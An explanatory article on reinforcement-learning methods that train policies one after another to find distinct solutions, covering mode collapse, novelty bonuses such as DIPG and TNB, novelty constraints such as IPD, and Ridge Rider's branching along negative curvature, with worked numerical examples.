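# Finding distinct solutions one at a time: training each new policy to differ from those found before

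## The problem: one task, several solutions, and training that keeps finding the same one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more. Many tasks have several good solutions that are very different from each other. A football team, for example, can score by passing through the middle or by crossing from the wing. Ordinary training finds one of these solutions, and running it again tends to produce the same one. Since about 2019, several research groups have tried to fix this by training solutions one after another and requiring each new one to differ from all the earlier ones while still pursuing the task reward.

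### A field with four landmarks

An agent (the program that acts) starts at the centre of a square field, with one landmark each to the north, east, south and west. Touching any landmark earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. If time runs out first, the agent gets nothing. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) used a task of this kind in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, with the landmarks half a unit from the centre and a limit of 16 steps.

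At each step the agent observes a state, here the positions of the four landmarks relative to itself, and picks an action. A *policy*, written π, is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the total reward, often with later rewards discounted slightly, and J(π) is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Without discounting, a policy that always walks straight east has J = 1, and one that wanders and touches a landmark in half its runs has J = 0.5.

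Policy-gradient training raises J by small steps. The experimenter runs the current policy, records what happened, and nudges the parameters of the network. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, which GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, take as the prototype of the family, the nudge for a single decision points in the direction

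E[ R · ∇ log π(action | state) ]

The term ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make the sampled action more likely, and the reward R scales this change. Actions that led to reward therefore become more probable. Actions the policy never tried are not in the sample, so they contribute nothing, however good they might have been.

Training of this sort stops at a *local optimum*, a policy whose return no small change can improve. "Always walk east" is one. Turning a few degrees makes the agent miss the east landmark without bringing it near the north one, and walking due north-east earns nothing. Each of the four landmarks has such a policy, and each policy has a basin of attraction, the surrounding region of initial policies from which training leads to it.

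### Why restarts come back to the same landmark

Suppose that an untrained policy, by the accident of its initial parameters, reaches the east landmark in 20% of its runs and each of the others in 10%, and misses in the remaining half. All four landmarks pay the same, so one might expect training to raise all four together and keep the proportions. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why it doesn't. They treat the choice of outcome as a single draw from a table of probabilities and follow the exact gradient. For any two outcomes i and j,

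d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is the current probability of an outcome and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Here the average is 0.5, so every landmark has an advantage of 0.5. The log-ratio of east to north then grows at 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of training time. East pulls ahead only because the policy already visits it more often, and the larger its lead in probability, the stronger the pull. The drift slows as misses become rare, since the advantages shrink towards zero, but it never turns round.

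A real network shares its parameters across all states, so this account is idealised. Sinha and colleagues blame the objective itself for the narrowing, which seems slightly too strong when rewards are equal. A policy that divided its visits evenly among the landmarks would also score J = 1, so the narrowing comes from the climbing procedure rather than the objective. Sampling noise makes the narrowing worse. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a single inferior action can, with positive probability, be sampled so many times in a row that the others are never sampled again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) points out that once a policy is nearly deterministic, it rarely draws the samples that would move it elsewhere.

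The obvious way to look for the other landmarks is to restart training from new random parameters. This works fairly well on a perfectly symmetrical field. If each run has an equal chance of ending at any of the four landmarks, it takes a little over eight restarts on average to see them all. Few tasks give every solution an equal chance. Zhou and colleagues also built a harder version of their field, in which the landmarks are 2, 1, ½ and ¼ times the normal size and give 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times the normal reward. From almost any initial parameters, an agent moving at random will reach the largest landmark first, and it is least likely to reach the smallest, which gives the highest reward. If only one restart in a hundred ends at a particular solution, finding that solution takes a hundred restarts on average.

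For one small game, the stag hunt, there is an exact bound on how often training finds the better solution. Two players each choose stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and if both take the hare, each gets 1. If only one hunts stag, that player gets a negative payoff c and the other gets 3. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, set ε = (4 − 3)/(1 − c) and proved that policy-gradient training from uniformly random starting policies reaches the stag solution with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). Moving towards stag raises a player's expected payoff only if the partner already hunts stag with probability above 1/(1 + ε), so unless at least one player starts above that threshold, both drift to the hare. With c = −100, the threshold is about 99% and the bound is roughly 2%. The number of restarts needed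 grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a harsher penalty makes the stag solution harder to find, even though its payoff is still 4.

The same thing happens outside toy games. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts trained an attacker 20 times, with different random seeds, to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an ice hockey game (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. When they instead trained attackers in sequence and withheld the reward for shots resembling earlier ones, ten rounds produced those two patterns and eight others.

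Language models' solutions become less varied in a similar way under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checking program rewards any correct answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) compared a model of about three billion parameters before and after such training, and its correct answers were less varied afterwards in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After one of the training methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

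### Reasons for wanting the others

One reason to learn several policies, even when every landmark gives the same reward, is that conditions change. If someone builds a wall to the east, an agent that has learned only that route has no alternative, but an agent with four policies can switch to another. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), who work on robot arms, give this robustness to variations in the task as a main reason for training several policies.

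Having several solutions also helps in training agents to work with different partners. In a cooperative game the right move depends on what the other player does, and an agent trained with one kind of partner may fail with another. In each training episode, Tang and colleagues paired the learning agent with a partner drawn at random from their collection of strategies. The agent wasn't told which partner it had, so it had to work out from the partner's behaviour whether to cooperate or compete. The variety of partners in training limits how adaptable such an agent can become.

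The hockey study shows a third use, finding out what behaviour a reward permits. Game testers want to find every exploit that beats the goalkeeper, but with ordinary training they must fix the first before they can find the next. Six of the strategies that sequential training produced matched exploits that human testers had already found by hand. People still had to judge which strategies were faults and which were legitimate hockey. Restarts can also miss the best solution, as in the stag hunt.

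### Two ways to state the problem

To ask for several different policies one needs a number for how different two policies are. Call it D(πᵢ, πⱼ), the *diversity measure*, and let δ, the *novelty threshold*, be the least difference that counts. The joint problem for M policies is then

maximise J(πₖ) for k = 1, …, M, subject to D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every pair i < j.

Population-based training addresses this directly by training all M policies at once and constraining each pair to differ. This is difficult because there are M(M − 1)/2 constraints, or 6 for four policies and 45 for ten, and because both policies in each pair keep changing during training.

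The iterative version takes the policies in order. In round k it asks for

the πₖ that maximises J(πₖ), subject to D(πₖ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for all j < k.

The earlier policies π₁, …, πₖ₋₁ are now *reference policies* that stay fixed while round k trains. The round has only k − 1 constraints, and M does not have to be chosen in advance. However, the search is greedy, so later rounds cannot revise an earlier choice, even one that leaves little room for the remaining solutions. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that iterative search can still match the total reward of joint search if the threshold is halved.

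Fu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a field with four landmarks. In round one there is nothing to avoid, and training finds the easiest landmark, say east. In round two the east-walking policy is a reference. Policies that resemble it no longer qualify, so training must end somewhere else, perhaps north. Round three excludes east and north and ends at west. Round four has three references and one landmark left, south, which training finds if it explores well enough. In a fifth round no new landmark remains, so training either fails to earn reward or finds a policy that satisfies the constraint without reaching a new landmark, such as one that walks a loop and then goes east.

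The results depend heavily on δ. Suppose D is the distance between the points where two policies finish. On Zhou and colleagues' field, neighbouring landmarks are about 0.71 apart and opposite ones 1.0 apart. With δ = 0.8, the search would find the east landmark, then the west, and then stop, because north and south are both too close to those already found. With δ = 0.05, a policy that touched the far side of the east landmark could count as new. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the best policy under the constraint may lie exactly on the boundary D = δ and would move back towards an old solution if the constraint were removed. Such a policy is not a local optimum of the task, only the nearest permitted point to one. They say a well-chosen threshold often avoids this.

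Braun and colleagues, following earlier work, instead maximise diversity while keeping each policy's J above a fixed fraction of the best achievable. This guards against policies that are different but useless. Zhou and colleagues object that in games with several players, the stable solutions can have very different payoffs. In the stag hunt above, a floor at half the best return would rule out the hare solution, so a search for all the game's solutions would miss it.

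### What every method has to decide

Depending on the method, D can compare the probabilities that two policies give to actions, the states they visit, or their whole trajectories. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a method named DOMiNO uses occupancies (how often a policy visits each state), while one named DIPG compares distributions of trajectories. Fuchs and colleagues used a much simpler rule, which they set on the advice of the game's developers. Two hockey strategies count as the same if they use the same type of shot from average positions within two metres of each other. This rule worked less well for one attacker that learned to shoot from two separate spots. The average position described its habits badly, and about a third of its shots could still earn reward in later rounds.

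One way to enforce the difference is to add a novelty bonus to the task reward, but the bonus has to be weighted. If the weight is too small, the agent goes east again, and if it is too large, the agent neglects the landmarks. GX-Chen and colleagues also object that such bonuses can rank a varied policy with poor reward above a less varied one with good reward. Another way is to make the requirement strict and give no task reward for behaviour that fails the test, as the hockey study did. The agent then has little to learn from as long as everything it tries fails.

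Last, someone has to decide when to stop searching. In the longer hockey experiment, the first ten rounds all produced attackers that scored in more than 10% of attempts, the study's cut-off. Only three of the last eleven rounds did, and the researchers ended the search manually after thirty rounds and 48 hours. A failed round doesn't prove that no solutions remain, since a different seed might have found one. Fu and colleagues leave the right number of rounds as an open question.

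The lack of an agreed definition of "distinct" complicates all three decisions. Fu and colleagues call consensus on how to formulate it elusive. Zhou and colleagues knew of no accepted measure for complicated team games, and found that the best way to tell strategies apart was to watch recordings of the games. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks where a program can label each correct answer, but the label means different things in different tasks. In their arithmetic puzzles, two solutions differ if they reach the same number by different steps, while in their map-colouring puzzles, two solutions differ only if the finished colourings do.

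## Up to 2020: from novelty bonuses to novelty constraints

### Ancestors in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation met the same problem decades earlier. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions with a fitness function and breeds the next generation from the best of them. After enough generations, the whole population tends to gather on one peak of that function. *A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) proposed running the algorithm several times and keeping each run away from the peaks found earlier. After each run, the experimenter multiplies the fitness function by a factor that is small at the peak just found and rises to 1 some distance away. This lowers the fitness around that peak, so the next run has to climb a different one, and it leaves peaks farther away unchanged. The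 experimenter has to guess how wide the lowered region should be. If it is too narrow, a rim of high fitness remains around the old peak, and if it is too wide, it also removes a neighbouring peak.

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, went further and dropped the objective altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps an archive of past behaviours, such as the points where a maze robot finished, and favours candidates whose behaviour lies in a sparse part of it. The score, as it appears in *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with an objective, is

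ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁, …, μₖ are the k archived behaviours nearest to x.

Novelty search ignores the objective because rewards can be deceptive, meaning that following them leads away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping begins with pushing them together. In the paper's deceptive maze, novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations to reach the goal than a search that rewarded progress towards it, and in a two-legged walking task its controllers walked further. But without the objective, a search has no basis for keeping good behaviours and discarding useless ones. Collecting several good solutions requires both a memory of past behaviour and the task reward. Two groups combined them for policy-gradient training in 2019.

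### DIPG: a bonus for unfamiliar trajectories

Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, wanted to give doctors a choice between comparable treatments, such as many small doses of a drug or a single large one. Their method, DIPG, compares policies by the trajectories they produce rather than by their network parameters, because two networks with very different parameters can behave identically.

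The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two probability distributions p and q. Take a class H of test functions. For each function h in the class, compute its average over samples from p and its average over samples from q. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in the class achieves:

MMD(p, q) = sup over h in H of ( E[h(x)] − E[h(y)] ), with x drawn from p and y from q.

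For a suitable class, defined by a similarity function k called a kernel, the search over test functions has an exact answer:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

The first and last terms measure how similar the samples from each distribution are to one another, and the middle term measures how similar they are across the two distributions. In DIPG, each sample is a trajectory, written as a single list of the states and actions from its first N steps, where N is the length of the shorter of the two trajectories being compared. The user can restrict the list to only states or only actions. The kernel is Gaussian, so it equals 1 for identical trajectories and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

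Suppose two policies each repeat a single trajectory, and the trajectories lie a distance d apart. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, which Masood and Doshi-Velez used, MMD² is 2 − 2exp(−d²/2). It is 0 at d = 0, 0.79 at d = 1 and 1.98 at d = 3, and never exceeds 2.

The first round is ordinary training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each update small. Later rounds start from new random parameters and maximise

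J(π) + α · min over j of MMD²(π, πⱼ)

so that only the most similar reference policy counts. The gradient of the second term requires no model of the environment. Like the REINFORCE gradient, it uses only the log-probabilities of the policy's own actions. One part of it makes trajectories less probable when they resemble the reference policy's. Another part makes them more probable when they resemble the new policy's other trajectories, so DIPG also pushes each policy to behave consistently.

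Masood and Doshi-Velez set α = 1 in every task and trained between two and four policies per task. With four goals placed symmetrically around the start, four rounds of DIPG produced nearly direct paths to all four. With one near goal and one far goal, two rounds found both. Ten random restarts of PPO also found these solutions, so DIPG's advantage was that it needed fewer runs, which is roughly what chance predicts on a symmetrical field. The methods differed more when a pit lay between the start and the goal. DIPG found both ways round, while the restarts found only one and in many cases missed the goal altogether. On simulated robots, DIPG and the restarts generally earned the highest returns. Two other methods, which seek variety in network parameters or in individual actions, produced very different trajectories that did the task badly.

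For the medical example, Masood and Doshi-Velez used hospital records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. They could not try new policies on patients, so they compared the probabilities that policies gave to the recorded courses of treatment. Instead of the return, they maximised the total probability of those courses, which keeps a policy close to what clinicians did. Reweighting the recorded outcomes gave estimated values of about 9.33 for the four resulting policies and 9.29 for the clinicians. This small gap is not evidence of better treatment, particularly because the policies were trained to imitate the clinicians. The four policies recommended different treatments for the one patient whose stay the paper plots. One nearly always chose a low dose of a drug that raises blood pressure with a medium amount of fluid, and two others gave weight to medium and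 high doses.

### How a bonus moves the answer

DIPG maximises the sum of return and novelty, and the best policy for a sum is usually not the best for either part. A policy with a single parameter x shows how large the effect can be. An earlier round found the optimum at x = 0. As x increases from there, the return falls as J(x) = 1 − x² to 0 at x = 1, then rises as J(x) = 1 − (x − 2)² to a second optimum at x = 2, where the second round should end. Both optima have a return of 1.

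Adding a novelty bonus β|x| with β = 1 makes the total on the second hill 1 − (x − 2)² + x. Its slope, −2(x − 2) + 1, is zero at x = 2.5, so training ends there with a return of only 0.75. For other weights, training ends at x = 2 + β/2 and the return is β²/4 below the hill's peak, so a small weight looks attractive.

But a small weight may not move the new policy away from the old solution. With β = 1, the slope on the first hill is −2x + 1, so a run that begins at x = 0.8 slides back to x = 0.5, still on the first hill. β has to reach 2 to carry every run over the dip at x = 1, but that moves the answer on the second hill to x = 3, where the return is 0. No value of β both gets every run off the first hill and keeps the answer at the second hill's peak.

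The shape of the bonus matters a great deal. DIPG's bonus flattens out with distance, so it pushes hardest near the old policy and hardly at all far away, much as Beasley and colleagues lowered the fitness around an old peak. If α(2 − 2exp(−x²/2)) replaces β|x|, where |x| is the distance between trajectories, then α = 1.65 is just enough to carry every run over the dip, to a solution at x = 2.28 with a return of 0.92. With α = 1 the bonus is too weak, and runs that begin on the first hill still return to the old solution. The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. A bonus that can never exceed 2 is large in a task with returns of about 1 and negligible in one with returns in the thousands, unless the experimenter rescales the rewards.

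### Scoring novelty with autoencoders

Zhang, Yu and Turk (2019), in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks*, tried to avoid choosing a weight. They also measured novelty differently, using autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. An autoencoder reproduces data like its training data well and other data badly, so its reconstruction error can measure how unfamiliar an input is.

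After each round, the researchers train a separate autoencoder on runs of the policy just found. A single network for all the earlier policies would forget the old ones unless the researchers kept or regenerated the old runs, and it might learn to reconstruct behaviour that no policy had yet shown. For a similar reason, they make the networks large enough to overfit slightly. The input is every third state from a stretch of 45 steps (every second state in two of the tasks), without the actions. Scoring short stretches gives the agent feedback during the run rather than only at the end.

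For a stretch of states s, the intrinsic reward (a reward that the training method adds to the task's own) is

r = −exp( −w · min over i of ‖Dᵢ(s) − s‖² )

where Dᵢ(s) is the reconstruction by the autoencoder for policy i, and w = 2. A perfectly familiar stretch has zero error for one of the autoencoders and earns −1. A squared error of 0.5 earns −0.37 and an error of 2 earns −0.02, so highly novel behaviour merely escapes a penalty.

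The task reward and the novelty reward each have a gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the two gradients are added, the longer one dominates. For example, a task gradient of (10, 0) and a novelty gradient of (0.6, 0.8) sum to (10.6, 0.8), which points almost the same way as the task gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead step in the direction that bisects the angle between the two gradients, and set the step's length to the average of the gradients' projections onto that direction. In this example the step is (4.4, 2.2), and making the task gradient ten times longer would not change its direction.

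When the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, a step along the bisector may improve neither objective much. The method then uses the task gradient with the part that would reduce novelty removed. For a task gradient of (10, 0) and a novelty gradient of (−0.6, 0.8), the step is (6.4, 4.8), which is at right angles to the novelty gradient. A small step in this direction improves the task objective and leaves novelty unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call the method the Task-Novelty Bisector (TNB).

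They compared it with a weighted sum of the same two rewards in a maze with four arms. The goals at the ends of the arms gave rewards of 500, 211, 63 and 8. Each method had five trials, and each trial trained four policies in sequence. Within a trial, all four policies of a novelty method started from the same random seed, so their differences could not be due to luck in the starting parameters.

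| Method | Average number of arms found, out of 4 | Trials that found the arms in order of reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with different seeds | 1.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 100 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 200 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 500 | 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 1000 | 4 | 0 of 5 |
| TNB | 4 | 4 of 5 |

As the weight rises, the search still finds every arm, but the later rounds no longer find the best remaining one. Stopping after two rounds might then leave a second policy worth 8 when one worth 211 was available. TNB kept the best-first order in four of five trials without tuning. Five trials are few, however, and a version that always used the bisector, even when the gradients conflicted, also found all four arms and kept the order in three trials.

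Two further tasks were deceptive. In one, the agent starts inside an open box with the goal outside it, and a penalty for distance draws it into the nearest wall. PPO with different seeds averaged 0.2 successes out of four policies per trial, the weighted sum 0.6 and TNB 1.2. In the other, a robot arm is boxed in the same way, and the averages out of five policies per trial were 0.2, 1.2 and 2.4. Failed policies helped because, once the first had run into the wall, the novelty reward steered later ones away from it, and some of them found the way out. Novelty search had overcome deception in the same way, but TNB also used the task reward throughout.

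For a simulated hopping robot, there was no list of solutions to check against, so Zhang and colleagues judged by eye that the policies had distinct styles, such as hopping with the torso bent backwards. They note a weakness in the method: if two good solutions begin the same way, as when two routes through a maze share a corridor, the novelty reward penalises the second for the shared part and may prevent its discovery. Scoring longer stretches might help but would delay the feedback.

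In the single-parameter example, TNB can also get stuck, depending on where the new policy starts. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the return and the novelty |x| both increase to the right, so TNB moves right and stops just past 2, which is much better than the bonus managed. But if the new policy starts at x = 5, the return increases to the left and the novelty to the right. With only one dimension, the policy can't move sideways, so removing the part of the task gradient that reduces novelty removes all of it. The policy stays at 5, where the return is −8. A network with thousands of parameters can nearly always move sideways, but TNB still prevents it from moving closer to the old policies while the two gradients conflict.

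### Replacing the bonus by a constraint

In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) criticize the earlier methods largely because of this restriction. A new policy with random parameters already differs from every policy found before. Competent policies, they argue, resemble one another more than they resemble random ones, so the new policy has to become more like its predecessors to learn the task, and a novelty term that is active from the start hinders this. They also note that near an optimum of the task, the task gradient shrinks to zero while the novelty gradient does not, so TNB's final result depends on how the experimenter defined novelty.

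Their alternative is to maximise the task return alone, subject to a minimum novelty δ. In the single-parameter example, the constraint |x| ≥ 1.5 excludes the old optimum and leaves the new one at x = 2, with a return of 1. A run that starts at x = 5 reaches it by following the return. The constraint |x| ≥ 2.5 is too strict and moves the answer to the boundary at x = 2.5, where the return is 0.75. The bonus with β = 1 ended up at the same point. The constraint |x| ≥ 0.5 is too loose, because a run that starts at x = 0.8 moves back towards the old optimum and stops at x = 0.5. Any threshold from 1 to 2 gives the right answer in this example, whereas no value of β did.

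Sun and colleagues measure novelty by comparing actions. In each state the new policy visits, they measure the distance between its action and the action a reference policy would take there. They average this distance over the run for each reference policy, and the smallest average is the new policy's novelty. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. When the policies' random noise is switched off, this is just the difference between the two actions. The comparison can be made at every step, without waiting for the run to end.

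The simplest of their algorithms, Interior Policy Differentiation (IPD), works as follows.

1. Run the current policy, and at every step compare its action with the one each reference policy would take in the same state.
2. Keep a moving average of the differences. For the first 20 steps or so, ignore it, since different strategies may begin alike.
3. After that, end the run as soon as the average for the closest reference policy falls below δ.
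4. Update the policy with ordinary PPO on the data collected.

IPD uses no novelty reward. A walking robot earns reward for as long as it keeps going, so a run that ends early loses the reward it would have earned later, and PPO learns to avoid the behaviour that ended it. IPD therefore depends on the agent having more reward to earn by continuing. In Zhang and colleagues' deceptive maze, where every step is penalized until the agent reaches the goal, ending a run early would spare the agent further penalties and could encourage it to imitate an old policy. Trajectory filtering, introduced in 2022, withholds task reward from runs that fail the novelty test instead of ending them early.

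IPD takes its name from interior-point methods in optimisation, which keep a search inside its permitted region by adding a term such as c · log(novelty − δ) to the objective. This term falls without limit as the search nears the boundary. (Sun and colleagues print it with a minus sign, which would reward approaching the boundary.) IPD ends the run at the boundary instead of using this term. A second algorithm, Constrained TNB, uses the bisector update only while novelty is below δ and otherwise follows the task gradient.

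Sun and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated walking robots. For each robot, they trained ten reference policies with PPO from different seeds, then ten more in sequence, so the last had to differ from nineteen others. The average task rewards were as follows.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with different seeds | 1292 | 2196 | 1127 |
| Weighted sum | 1253 | 1992 | 1091 |
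| TNB | 1699 | 1788 | 887 |
| Constrained TNB | 1721 | 2405 | 1251 |
| IPD | 2536 | 2282 | 1875 |

The scores vary widely between policies, with a standard deviation of 557 for IPD on the hopper, so the smaller gaps mean little. The TNB row also differs slightly from the 2019 method, because Sun and colleagues replaced the autoencoders with their own action-based measure, which they used for every method. Even so, IPD scored far higher than ordinary PPO on two of the three robots. On the hopper, most PPO runs learned to leap as far as possible and fall over. The constraint improved the return by ruling out this poor solution, so later policies learned to keep hopping.

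With a novelty constraint, training maximises only the task reward, but satisfying the constraint can still lower the return. Under |x| ≥ 2.5 the agent gave up return to satisfy the constraint, just as it did for the bonus. Sun and colleagues conclude that a constraint removes the trade-off between novelty and reward, but in their own experiments the stricter constraint lowered returns when they raised the threshold too far. A bonus like β|x| is worse in this respect, because it shifts the solution even when the new solution is already different enough.

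A constrained method preserves the task goal only if the threshold suits the task, and the experimenter rarely knows where the other optima lie. By default, Sun and colleagues set the threshold, δ, to the average difference between PPO policies trained from different seeds, which adapts to the robot and needs no tuning. But different seeds often produce the same strategy, as most of the hopper runs did. When they do, the average difference is mostly variation within one strategy, and a new policy can exceed δ by carrying out that strategy slightly differently.

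## 2020 to 2021: Ridge Rider and branching along the curvature of the loss

The methods of 2019 and 2020 compare each new policy with the reference policies and penalise or forbid similarity. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) instead makes copies of a single starting policy, moves them in directions at right angles to one another, and relies on the shape of the loss to carry them to different solutions. It keeps no reference policies and does not penalise similarity.

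The loss, L, is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In reinforcement learning it is minus the expected return, −J, so good policies are low points of L. Ridge Rider works in principle for any smooth loss, and some of its tests are on image classifiers.

### Slopes, curvature and saddle points

The gradient gives the slope of the loss in each parameter. The *Hessian*, H, is the square table of second derivatives, and it describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. An *eigenvector* of the Hessian is a direction e for which

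H e = λ e

so a small step along e changes the gradient only along e itself. The number λ, the eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction. Where λ is positive, the loss bends upwards like a valley floor. Where it is negative, the loss bends downwards like the top of a hill.

At a *saddle point* the gradient is zero, but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, as on a mountain pass. A small step either way along a direction of negative curvature lowers the loss. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other, so those with negative eigenvalues give separate ways down. Parker-Holder and colleagues call these directions ridges.

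A loss with two parameters shows why the choice of direction matters:

L = −2x² + x⁴ − 0.5y² + 0.05y⁴ + 3x²y²

At the origin the gradient is zero, and the eigenvectors are the x axis, with curvature −4, and the y axis, with curvature −1. (Strictly, the origin is a hilltop, because the loss falls in every direction, but the argument needs only the falling directions.)

Starting gradient descent from slightly different points near the origin fails as a way to find several solutions, because each step multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, x grows by a factor of 1.4 per step and y by only 1.1. From (0.01, 0.01), ten steps multiply x by about 28 and y by about 2.5. The path bends towards the x axis and ends at (1, 0), where L = −1. Starting with a negative x leads to (−1, 0), which has the same loss.

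Two lower minima lie on the y axis at (0, ±√5), where L = −1.25. Gradient descent starting at y = 0.01 would reach one of them only if x started within a millionth of zero. Ridge Rider sends one pair of copies along the x axis and another pair along the y axis. The second pair follows the gentler slope down to the lower minima.

### The algorithm, from start to fingerprint

Ridge Rider needs a starting point that does not already favour one solution. A symmetry of the loss is a rearrangement of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged, such as swapping the parameters for two actions that always earn the same reward. The *maximally invariant saddle* is the point with the smallest gradient among those that no symmetry moves. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, Parker-Holder and colleagues look for it by minimising

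|∇J| − c · entropy(π), with c > 0

where the entropy is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions. For a neural network, they start with all the weights near zero.

The algorithm then computes the eigenvectors at this point and keeps those with negative curvature, or only a fixed number of the most negative ones. Each eigenvector kept can give two copies, one for each direction along the ridge. The algorithm stores the copies in an archive. Training becomes a tree search, and the experimenter chooses the order in which to explore the copies, for example by trying every first choice before any second choice.

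Each copy moves by repeated steps

θ ← θ − α e

where θ stands for all the parameters. The gradient plays no part in the step. Since the Hessian changes from place to place, the algorithm recomputes its eigenvectors after every step and continues along the one that overlaps most with the previous direction. Overlap here is the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means no turn at all.

Matching by overlap is necessary because the ranking of the eigenvalues can change. On the y axis of the example, the curvature is −4 + 6y² across the axis and −1 + 0.6y² along it. The two are equal at y ≈ 0.75. Before that point, the y direction has the second most negative curvature, and after it, the y direction has the most negative. A rule that always took the second eigenvector would leave the axis there, while the overlap rule continues along it.

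The experimenter chooses a heuristic for ending a ride, such as stopping when the curvature is no longer negative, when the loss stops falling, or when the new direction overlaps too little with the old one. The algorithm then computes the eigenvectors again and branches from the new point. If no negative curvature remains, gradient descent can continue to a minimum. In the example, the curvature along the y axis reaches zero at y ≈ 1.29, where L is about −0.69, and gradient descent then continues to the minimum at y = √5.

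The list of choices made along the way is the solution's *fingerprint*. For example, the fingerprint [2, 1] means the second ridge at the start and the first ridge at the next branching point. The search uses fingerprints instead of an archive of past behaviours to keep track of what it has tried. They record the branches taken, but not how the resulting policies behave.

### What the theorems guarantee

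The main theorem gives a minimum decrease in the loss over two consecutive steps along a ridge. The Hessian must change by at most β per unit of distance, and the gradient's component along the eigenvector being followed must be at least γ times the gradient's length. The step size α must be at most γ²/(16β) times the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue. Under these conditions, the two steps lower the loss by at least γα times the length of the gradient. The proof also relies on the curvature along the ridge being negative.

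The gap matters because eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can turn sharply when the Hessian changes slightly. Where two eigenvalues meet, as at y ≈ 0.75 in the example, the gap is zero and the theorem allows no step. The ride still continues here because the y axis remains an eigenvector on both sides of that point.

The gradient is zero at the saddle, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loss decreases there. A separate argument shows that if the steps from the saddle are small, the loss falls at every step as long as the curvature stays negative and the eigenvectors along the path keep a positive overlap with one another.

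Both results concern decreasing the loss, and neither proves that two ridges end at different solutions. A novelty constraint enforces that difference directly. Starting the ridges in orthogonal directions separates their parameters, but not necessarily the behaviour of the resulting policies.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

A network with n parameters has a Hessian with n² entries. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With one hidden layer of 128 units, the classifier had about 100,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have about ten billion entries.

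The approximate version of Ridge Rider never builds this table. It uses Hessian-vector products, which give H v for a chosen vector v by differentiating twice:

H v = ∇( (∇L) · v )

Repeated multiplication by H makes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue dominate, and variations on this procedure recover the most negative ones. After each step along the ridge, the algorithm corrects its estimate of the eigenvector by gradient descent on

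‖ (1/λ) H e − e ‖², with e scaled to length 1

which is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. A second theorem shows that the estimate converges exponentially fast if the last step was short and the neighbouring eigenvalues are well separated.

With this version the classifier reached about 98% accuracy. Following the initial eigenvector without correcting it never gave more than 90% accuracy in a sweep of 2,000 random settings. The first ridge also affected the order of learning. Ridges with the most negative curvature led the network to learn the digits 0 and 1 first, while those ranked above 30 led it to learn features of the digit 8. But a different order of learning is a weaker difference than a different strategy, because two networks can learn the same things in different orders.

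### Counting solutions in decision trees

The reinforcement learning test used a task whose solutions can be counted. An agent starts at the top of a binary tree and goes left or right at each node until it reaches an end node, which gives a reward of either −1 or 10. Each method's score was the percentage of the solutions with reward 10 that it found. The policy was a table, and Parker-Holder and colleagues computed its expected return exactly by adding up the rewards of the end nodes, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. The gradients and Hessians therefore contained no sampling noise.

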